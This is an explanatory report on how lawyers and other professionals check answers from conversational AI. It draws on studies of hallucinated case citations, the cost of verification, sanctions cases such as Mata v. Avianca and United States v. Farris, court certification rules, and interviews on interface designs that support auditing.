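# How professionals check answers from conversational AI, and which interface designs help them

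## What checking an AI answer involves

Verifying an AI answer means finding out whether it is correct before relying on it. This matters most to people who are responsible for the result, such as a lawyer who signs a court filing or a physician who acts on a summary of the evidence. American lawyers have a duty to verify, which *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) traces to the American Bar Association's Model Rules 3.3, on candour towards the court, and 1.1, on competence. Under these rules, a lawyer must confirm before filing that each cited authority supports the claim attached to it. Lawyers call this cite-checking, and the practice is much older than AI chatbots.

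### Where the answer comes from

Conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. These models learn statistical patterns from a very large amount of text, then generate new text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to follow. Further training shapes them to answer questions and follow instructions. They can answer without looking anything up. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false, invented or unsupported by the cited source.

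*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains statistically why this happens. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contained no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most AI tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises the score, and developers tune their models to score well. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Case citations are more like birthdays than spelling, because their volume and page numbers are arbitrary.

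In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents, and the model then writes an answer based on them, usually with citations. The user can then open the sources, which a bare chatbot answer does not provide. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) lists poor transparency about sources among the reasons attorneys find generated answers hard to verify. The answer is still not a database record, however. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly told courts that they had not known AI could fabricate, or had taken the tool for something like Westlaw, a subscription database of court decisions. With RAG, the documents may well come from such a database, but the model still generates the sentences about them.

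### Five checks on one citation

Suppose a lawyer asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit because the tenant left no forwarding address. The system answers that a landlord who misses the thirty-day deadline forfeits the deposit even if the tenant left no forwarding address, and cites *Marlow v. Quayside Lettings*, 88 State Rep. 412, 419 (2011). The case, the rule and the series of law reports are invented. The decision would start on page 412 of volume 88, and 419 is the pincite, the page where the supporting passage should appear.

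The lawyer can find out in seconds whether the source exists by typing the citation into a database. The same screen shows whether the citation leads to the source named, or whether page 412 of volume 88 holds, say, a shipping dispute between two other parties. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted failures of just these two checks. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, but the rate of false citations had already stopped falling steadily. The newer models also cited more cases per document and more obscure ones, which a lawyer is less likely to recognise.

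Checking whether the source supports the statement takes longer, because someone has to read page 419 and probably the pages around it. The court in *Marlow* may have held that the landlord forfeits the deposit only if it knew where the tenant had gone, in which case the answer would be wrong even though the case is real and on topic. Verma reproduces an actual filing of this sort, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a quotation that the opinion does not contain. A reader can catch a false quotation by searching the opinion, but has to use judgement to decide whether the opinion supports a proposition. When three legal analysts labelled ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs for Verma, they agreed unanimously on 90% of those from opinions and 80% of those from briefs.

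The lawyer also has to check whether *Marlow* is still in force, since a later court may have overruled it or the legislature may have changed the deadline. A citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that overruled it, gives a first indication in seconds. The lawyer then has to read the later decision to find out whether it affected this particular point.

The last check is whether anything important is missing. The answer may have left out an exemption for short lets, or a line of cases that reaches the opposite conclusion. An omission has no cited source for the lawyer to open, so the only way to find it is to search afresh, which can take nearly as much work as doing the research without AI.

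Other groupings are possible. Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five types. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, separates failures of existence, fidelity and applicability. One of its examples is a "Public Data Management Regulation" that looked official but matched no law the checkers could find.

### Reliance, trust and the error detection rate

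Reliance means accepting and acting on an AI answer. Trust is an attitude, and it may not match reliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw plausible-sounding explanations that were unrelated to the predictions. That group followed the AI less often but reported trusting it more. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the result is fragile, but it is a reason not to treat satisfaction surveys as a measure of what users do.

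Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that users identify as wrong. This rate can be very low even when overall accuracy looks good. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each judge the same 100 answers, of which 92 are right and 8 are wrong.

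| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements | Error detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 92% | 0% |
| B | 90 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 92% | 25% |
| C | 86 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 92% | 75% |

Reviewer A accepted everything without reading it. A study that reported only accuracy could not tell A from C.

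Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by its outcome, as the definition above does. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible, but the definition calls that decision inappropriate on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's answer whenever the AI can be expected to do better. That seems right as advice on how to decide, but a judge who finds a false citation in a brief will still grade the outcome.

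### When a check pays

Nobody checks everything. A check is worth making when

(chance of error) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss if missed) > cost of the check.

Suppose 6% of citations like *Marlow* are wrong in a way that matters, reading the cited pages catches 80% of those errors, and an error that reaches the court takes ten hours to fix. Reading the pages then saves an average of 28.8 minutes per citation (0.06 × 0.8 × 600), so it is worth doing if it takes 12 minutes. In an internal note, where an error might take one hour to fix, the same reading saves an average of only 2.9 minutes, and a busy lawyer will skip it.

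If the interface opens the decision at the right passage, reading takes two minutes, and the check is worth doing even for the internal note. But if the passage on screen leaves out the paragraph with the exception, the chance of catching an error might fall to one in two. The check would then save 1.8 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes. Reading time and the chance of catching an error are the two terms that the display of an answer can change directly. The chance of error depends on the model and what it retrieves, and the loss depends on the situation, although a display can change what the user believes about either.

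Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller version of the rule that subtracts the effort of redoing the work from the benefit of catching an error and allows for the redone work being wrong too. They also separate the worker's losses from the institution's. An associate who loses little from a missed error can rationally check less than the firm wants, even without bias or misplaced trust. Sanctions shift some of the firm's loss onto the lawyer, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that this is why lawyers still check. That explanation is incomplete, since Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing.

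*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model to show why better AI may not reduce the share of drafts that go out with errors. Suppose that finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it loses c minutes. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an existing error is about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. If a share q of drafts contains an error, that minute of checking saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile only while q exceeds κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above that threshold, a worker who checks optimally lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is, because the worker checks less as the AI improves. Making errors faster to find lowers κ, which reduces the share that get through.

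The model treats κ, the cost of verification, as fixed, which may be too optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so very accurate output could cost more to verify. Lijo's calculation also assumes that the worker knows the true error rate. If the true rate is above 8.5%, a worker who believes it is ten times lower saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted.

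*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that because lawyers have a duty to verify AI output by hand, they spend the time saved in drafting on checking, and the net value is "often negligible". A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that this argument offers no new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI for gains on particular parts of a file. Both can be right, because the paradox depends on the type of check. It applies when a lawyer must search for missing authority, but hardly at all when the lawyer only has to confirm that a case exists.

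*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five online studies with 731 participants that tested whether people behave as the rule implies. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the path to it, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

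The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, which are tedious to solve alone. The written list of turns did no better than showing no path, presumably because tracing it was as much trouble as solving the maze. In an exploratory study, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

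Over-reliance therefore depended on how much effort checking took and how well it was rewarded, which counts against the idea that people simply defer to machines. It is less clear how far this applies to professionals, because the participants were crowdworkers with little at stake and the explanations made every error visible. A false statement of law that cites a real case has no such visible sign of error.

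Outside the laboratory, the only evidence is people's own accounts. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the users among them, 11% described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation. One said they trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would do no harm, and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

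### Explanations as a means of checking

An explanation is text or marking that shows the user why the system gave its answer or why to believe it. Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful to someone deciding a particular case only to the extent that they help that person verify the answer.

1. A person receives an AI recommendation on one case and makes the final decision. The hope is that the two together will do better than either alone.
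2. For that, the person must accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. Someone who cannot tell them apart can only follow the AI blindly, ignore it, or do the task from scratch.
3. An explanation therefore improves decisions to the extent that it makes correctness cheaper to establish.
4. Most explanations describe how the model arrived at its output, for instance which words weighed most. A wrong answer can have a credible reason behind it, and a right answer can come with a bad one.
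5. Many tasks allow no cheap check, whatever the explanation. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld conclude that explanations will rarely help, and they support this with a table of 29 published results. In all five results where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. Among the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence score produced a gain without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves when the outcomes were already published, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

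They treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and one of their thought experiments is closely relevant to law. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them proves very little, and they conjecture that the user would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a highlighted passage from *Marlow* may settle whether the case supports the sentence, but not whether a contrary case exists. If the theory holds for legal tools, source passages should raise the error detection rate for unsupported statements but have little effect on the rate for omissions. A fluent account of the system's reasoning should help with neither, and it might do harm, since several of the studies they review found that the mere presence of an explanation made people trust the AI more.

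Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A chatbot can give a plausible explanation that is not faithful. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, describe a traveller who asks an assistant why it picked a destination. The assistant replies that he mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. Those preferences may have driven the choice, or the assistant may have used them to construct a reason afterwards, and the traveller cannot tell which.

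Citations have the same ambiguity. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of the citations in retrieval-based answers were unfaithful, meaning that the model had relied on what it learned in training and attached a matching document afterwards. This hardly matters to the lawyer with page 419 open, who can check whether the page supports the sentence. Fok and Weld make the same point about single decisions generally. Faithfulness matters more to someone trying to predict where a system will fail next, but the tools for measuring it are still weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, since researchers can test it only through proxies, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

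## Invented citations in court filings

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first widely publicised case of hallucinated citations began with a late injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, but Mata's complaint dated from February 2022. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers needed a precedent for their argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the researcher Damien Charlotin, records that they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases.

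ChatGPT supplied at least six decisions that did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly from a federal appeals court. After Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers filed what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which cited more cases that did not exist.

The full text of an opinion is normally good evidence that a case is real, but not if it comes from the same source as the citation. The ChatGPT of early 2023 had no database of judgments to search for *Varghese*, so it generated text resembling an opinion by the same process that had produced the name and page number. Asking a chatbot whether a case is real has the same flaw. If the model cannot look anything up, its answer is based on the patterns that produced the citation, and may well be yes whether or not the case exists.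 A database search works as a check because it can return no results.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* stresses that he penalized them more for continuing to vouch for the cases after the warning than for using ChatGPT. The paper also argues that a language model is most likely to invent authority on unsettled questions like the one in this case, where a lawyer badly wants a precedent and few exist. Its supporting calculation is only suggestive, because it uses a drastically simplified model with illustrative numbers.

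### Five types of false citation

Citing a case that does not exist is the crudest kind of error, but not the only one. Liu and colleagues reviewed court files and sorted false citations into five types.

| Type | Example from a court file | What it takes to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" in a Nevada federal court. No such case exists. | A database search |
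| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. | The same search, if the reader compares the names |
| Wrong pincite | A lawyer in Ohio gave no page numbers at all, and the court warned that it would disregard such citations. | Opening the decision at the cited page, in a copy that shows page numbers |
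| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts to police themselves. The quoted words are not in the decision. | A word search within the opinion |
| Misrepresented content | A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words. The opinion contains no such rule. | Reading the opinion and judging what it supports |

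In the Ohio example, the pincite was missing. The researchers planted a wrong one in a test brief by changing page 514 to page 511. Such an error is hard to notice and usually does little harm if the passage is nearby. It is also awkward to check, because free copies of decisions may lack the original page numbers. An automatic checker built on GPT-5 found only 52.8% of wrong pincites, compared with 95.2% of misquotations.

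Checking a non-existent case can take longer than the table suggests. The citation "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" gives no volume or page number, so a reader has to search by name, and an empty result might only mean that the database has a gap. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection and opens the case if there is one.

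Hicks also describes two kinds of mistakes outside the five types. A brief may rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside, which a citator can reveal, or it may concede a point that the client could have won. The legal AI company Harvey found both in a test of briefs written by the strongest models. Every case in a brief that concedes such a point can be real and correctly quoted, and only a lawyer who knows the client's position is likely to notice the concession.

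### How often it happens

Liu and colleagues reached their count of more than 1,000 filings by combining their own search with public datasets, including Charlotin's. His database has since grown to 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before the court addressed them. Most entries involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

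Part of the explanation is that the tools get citations wrong. GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested, got 6.57% of its case citations wrong. All eight had been the default model for free ChatGPT users, and the prompts asked for documents like those that had got real filers into trouble. The test did not count misquotations or misrepresented holdings, so any such errors would be in addition to the 6.57%.

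The risk of a false citation grows with the number of cases a brief cites. If a brief cites ten cases and each has an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or about 49%. At the 2024 low of 1.23%, it would be about 12%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make both figures too high, but a lawyer who regularly files such briefs without checking would still file a false citation before long.

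The shift towards less familiar cases was large. Later decisions had cited the median case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o release.

### *United States v. Farris*

A database search would have exposed the citations in *Mata* but found nothing wrong with those in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky and was appealing a sentencing enhancement for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, used CoCounsel, the AI platform that comes with Westlaw, for the appeal. The judges explain that they first suspected Howe because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

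The judges then found three false quotations. One was attributed to the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. All three sources exist, but none contains the quoted words, and the judges could not find similar wording in any relevant authority.

The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It stated that the court in *Washington* had reversed an enhancement like the one Farris was challenging, when that court had upheld it. The court in *Anthony* did overturn an enhancement, but over a question of counting that had no bearing on Farris's challenge. The brief quoted that court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, when the defendant had conceded doing so.

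Howe told the court that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He said he then worked on the draft for six hours, and prepared the reply brief in the same way. He evidently did not read *Washington* in that time, since its pages on the enhancement show that the court in that case upheld it.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from another lawyer, which further delayed his client's appeal. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, and warned that lawyers must know the risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". In support, it cited an audit of legal research products that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*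 (2026).

### *Leiske v. Kidd*

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees, false statements of law remained in a brief after it was corrected. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) described the events in an order of 1 July. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented propositions of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and they filed a corrected brief.

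The corrected brief no longer had quotation marks around the false statements, but it still included the statements. For instance, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit. When the defendants objected again, Richard Rollo, the partner who had signed the brief, complained that they should have raised the matter with him first. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments.

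The correction had made the errors harder to find because, without quotation marks, the same sentence reads as a paraphrase, which readers cannot check by searching for its exact words.

Will wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to verify by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program. Her order asked Rollo what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases they had used, whether any attorney had checked the cited text, and whether he had read the opinions himself before filing the correction. In November she fined him $2,500 but did not fine the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

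According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments and left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

Other corrections have gone wrong in similar ways. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The legal data company Vaquill AI reports that the court called this a cover-up, and that the $110,204.38 penalty is the largest in the database for an American lawyer. According to Masnick (2026), lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

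### The reasons lawyers gave

Lawyers' publicly known explanations for not checking citations usually come from statements to a judge who is considering a penalty, so they are probably incomplete. Lack of time comes up repeatedly in the orders that Liu and colleagues collected. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer said that he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but sanctioned only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

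Some lawyers thought a colleague had checked the citations, as in *Leiske*, and others thought the software had. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose team filed non-existent authorities across eight documents. She said she had believed her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and ran its own citation check, but neither was true. In the early cases, lawyers commonly said they did not know AI could invent a case. She seems instead to have known that citations needed checking and to have wrongly believed that the platform had checked them. A tool could prevent that mistake by listing which checks it has and has not run.

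A few lawyers gave untrue explanations. A Colorado lawyer noticed before a hearing that his citations were fake, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. A federal prosecutor told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake and left out that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

None of these lawyers told a judge that checking had not seemed worth the effort, but the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits predicts that some of them thought so.

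### What the rules require

American courts could already punish lawyers for invented citations under existing rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. Delaware's Court of Chancery has an equivalent rule. In *Mata*, Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and other courts have since quoted the line.

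The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 took the same approach. It applies existing duties such as competence, candour and supervision to generative AI (GAI) and creates no new disclosure requirement, as Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* explains. The opinion also tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI use. How much verification a lawyer owes "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A better tool may justify a lighter check of an internal memo, but the Sixth Circuit in *Farris* told lawyers who rely on AI to examine every citation they put before the court.

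The duty a lawyer breaks by filing a fake case depends on what the lawyer knew. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, a lawyer who files one unknowingly has failed in competence and diligence. A lawyer who learns that the case is false, or has strong reason to suspect it, and still relies on it breaches the duty of candour.

On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, went further and posted a rule on human review. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, if a filing violates the rule, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, or decide the appeal against the person who filed it. It can also impose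 fines or make that person pay some of the other side's legal fees.

A state court had already adopted a similar requirement, although Henderson calls the move unprecedented. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a responsible person to verify the accuracy of any part of a filing that AI produced or modified. That plainly covers errors like those in *Leiske*, such as a false paraphrase of a real case, while a certificate about authorities and quotations might not if a lawyer takes verifying an authority to mean confirming that it exists.

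The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it. The commentary in *Law Week Colorado* argues that a judge who thinks a lawyer is filing unread AI output should enforce Rule 11 against that lawyer. This argument is persuasive for lawyers, who already certify by signing a filing that they have checked it. It is weaker for people representing themselves, who account for most of Charlotin's entries and may never have heard of Rule 11. They might first learn from a certification requirement that they need to check their citations.

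### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls expecting in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would make other lawyers more careful, an expectation he now calls naive. Vaquill AI's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. One interpretation is that sanctions have failed, and some courts agree. An Indiana federal court, for example, raised its penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who filed more invented citations after promising a court that it would not happen again.

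The penalties may be too small or too rare to change much. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Courts are also more lenient with lawyers who admit their errors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his errors quickly, and the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty than the $2,500 fine if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors, but it also reduces the penalty for not having checked.

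Alternatively, the count may have risen because far more people use AI to write court documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The estimate is rough, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. But if use has grown anywhere near that much, the share of AI-assisted filings with fake citations could have fallen while the number of such filings rose.

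The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of the drop may be due to delays in recording. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 fourth-quarter cases at the end of that period, so at least 33 of the additions must have been cases from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise.

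Even if the decline is real, lawyers may not be checking more. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced more false citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024, but their test ended before the 2026 models appeared, so both accounts could be right.

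The kind of error may be changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. Those are harder to discover than a non-existent case, so Charlotin's count could fall while the number of false statements reaching the courts stays the same.

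## How lawyers and researchers say they check

Court records mostly show cases where a check failed or nobody checked. Evidence of what professionals do on an ordinary day comes mostly from interviews and surveys, in which people describe their own habits.

The most detailed study of lawyers, *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers work outside the courts. The researchers interviewed 18 lawyers who handle takeovers, stock market listings, compliance and contracts. One of the researchers advertised on social media, and the first volunteers brought in colleagues. The sample is junior. Ten of the lawyers had practised for eighteen months or less, and only three for more than four years. Eleven used generative AI frequently or very frequently, and one had never used it. Junior lawyers do much of a firm's groundwork, so they know the steps well,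 but they probably seldom make the final decision on whether a check was good enough.

### Fact verification and where AI enters it

Han and colleagues use "fact verification" to mean establishing the facts behind a deal or a legal opinion, such as who really owns a company. The practice predates AI and covers more than checking AI answers.

The lawyers described roughly the same order of work. They begin with the client's aims and the applicable law. Of the 18 lawyers, 15 considered this step essential because it determines what needs checking. They then read the client's contracts and financial documents and compare them with company databases such as Tianyancha and Qichacha, which show a Chinese company's registration, shareholders and past lawsuits. Interviews with executives, shareholders and outsiders can reveal what the documents omit, such as a deal between related companies. For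 a stock market listing or a major investment, lawyers also visit the site to confirm that the business operates as described, and 12 of the 18 called these visits critical. They may return to an earlier step when they learn something new.

Fourteen lawyers complained that public records are scattered across platforms. One with six years' experience said that some platforms update late, so "you can't tell if missing data means it doesn't exist". Thirteen said that companies may curate even their public disclosures to look good. Case citations rarely have this problem, because a court decision is authoritative about what the court decided. A company's shareholder list, however, may hide an owner who holds shares through someone else, so an AI system could summarise the list accurately and still mislead the lawyer.

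The lawyers use AI mostly for supporting tasks in this work, such as getting an overview of an unfamiliar industry, a checklist for an investigation or keywords for a database search. Ten said it saved time and effort in drafting routine documents. Some also ask it to scan a contract for risks, and one has it go through every clause and cite the legal basis for each warning. The lawyers did not think AI could decide whether a fact was credible or the evidence complete.

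### From the AI's answer to the official text

A lawyer who works on mergers said she uses the data cited in an AI's answer to find the original links, then compares the AI's reasoning with the original material. If the answer interprets a regulation or policy, she also checks it against the official text. This last step matters because the linked page may be unreliable. Another lawyer warned that false regulations are easy to come across online.

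Interviewees said that this backtracking can take longer than doing the work by hand. Han and colleagues did not time it, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a lawyer working by hand spends 15 minutes finding the right regulation, 10 reading it and 5 writing the advice, or 30 minutes in total. Starting from an AI answer, she spends 8 minutes tracing it to the official text, 10 reading and comparing, and 2 adjusting the wording, or 20 in total. If the answer is wrong, she loses the 18 minutes spent tracing and comparing and still has 30 minutes of manual work to do, which brings the total to 48. On average, the AI saves her time only if fewer than about 36% of its answers are wrong.

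If she knows the field and can find the regulation in 5 minutes, the manual route takes 20 minutes. The AI then saves no time even if it is always right, and any error makes it slower than the manual route. This would explain why the lawyers find AI most useful in fields they do not know, where searching by hand is slow. But they are also least able to notice mistakes in those fields. Twelve of the 18 said that unfamiliar technical or regional rules slowed them down and made them more likely to overlook something.

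An invented regulation may take the most effort to check because, as with an invented case, an empty search result might only mean that the database is incomplete. One lawyer said that false answers are often logically structured and seem well supported, and that only later checking shows that the original text doesn't exist.

Fifteen of the 18 agreed that professional accountability makes AI errors more serious. A lawyer is liable for any false statement in a draft, whoever or whatever wrote it. This liability raises the loss from a missed error in the cost-benefit rule for checking.

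Confidentiality adds work before lawyers can use the AI. Fourteen lawyers raised it as a concern, because the documents that most need checking are often the most sensitive. One removes trade secrets and personal details from contracts by hand before uploading them. Another has a tool that removes names and identity numbers with one click, but it is not precise enough to use without checking its output. Clients can also forbid the use of AI.

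### The design requirements

Nine lawyers wanted AI to take over preparatory work such as organising interview recordings. Seven wanted it to show more clearly where its statements come from. One asked for shareholder information to come with a link or a dated screenshot of the official register. Another wanted each conclusion linked to the full text of the law behind it.

Han and colleagues use the interviews to propose requirements for systems that lawyers can audit. Some requirements follow closely from what the lawyers said, while others depend more on the researchers' own reasoning.

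| Requirement | What the system would do | Basis in the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable sources | Attach a source to each extracted fact, flag conflicting dates and keep an audit trail | Strong: seven lawyers asked for transparency, and 14 described scattered records |
| Marked inferences | Separate copied text from paraphrase and from the AI's own inferences, and mark weak connections | Fairly strong: lawyers had met convincing statements with no source and had to work out which parts to rely on |
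| Visible changes | Show what a summary condensed, omitted or reframed | Indirect: lawyers want to inspect originals, but none of those quoted describes a summary that changed a document's meaning |
| Human sign-off | Require the lawyer's confirmation before adopting the AI's way of organising the evidence | Strong on the principle: 15 lawyers stressed accountability, and several said people must do the final check |
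| Reversible steps | Let the lawyer return to the evidence as it stood before the AI changed it | Weak: it follows from accountability, but no quoted lawyer asks for it |

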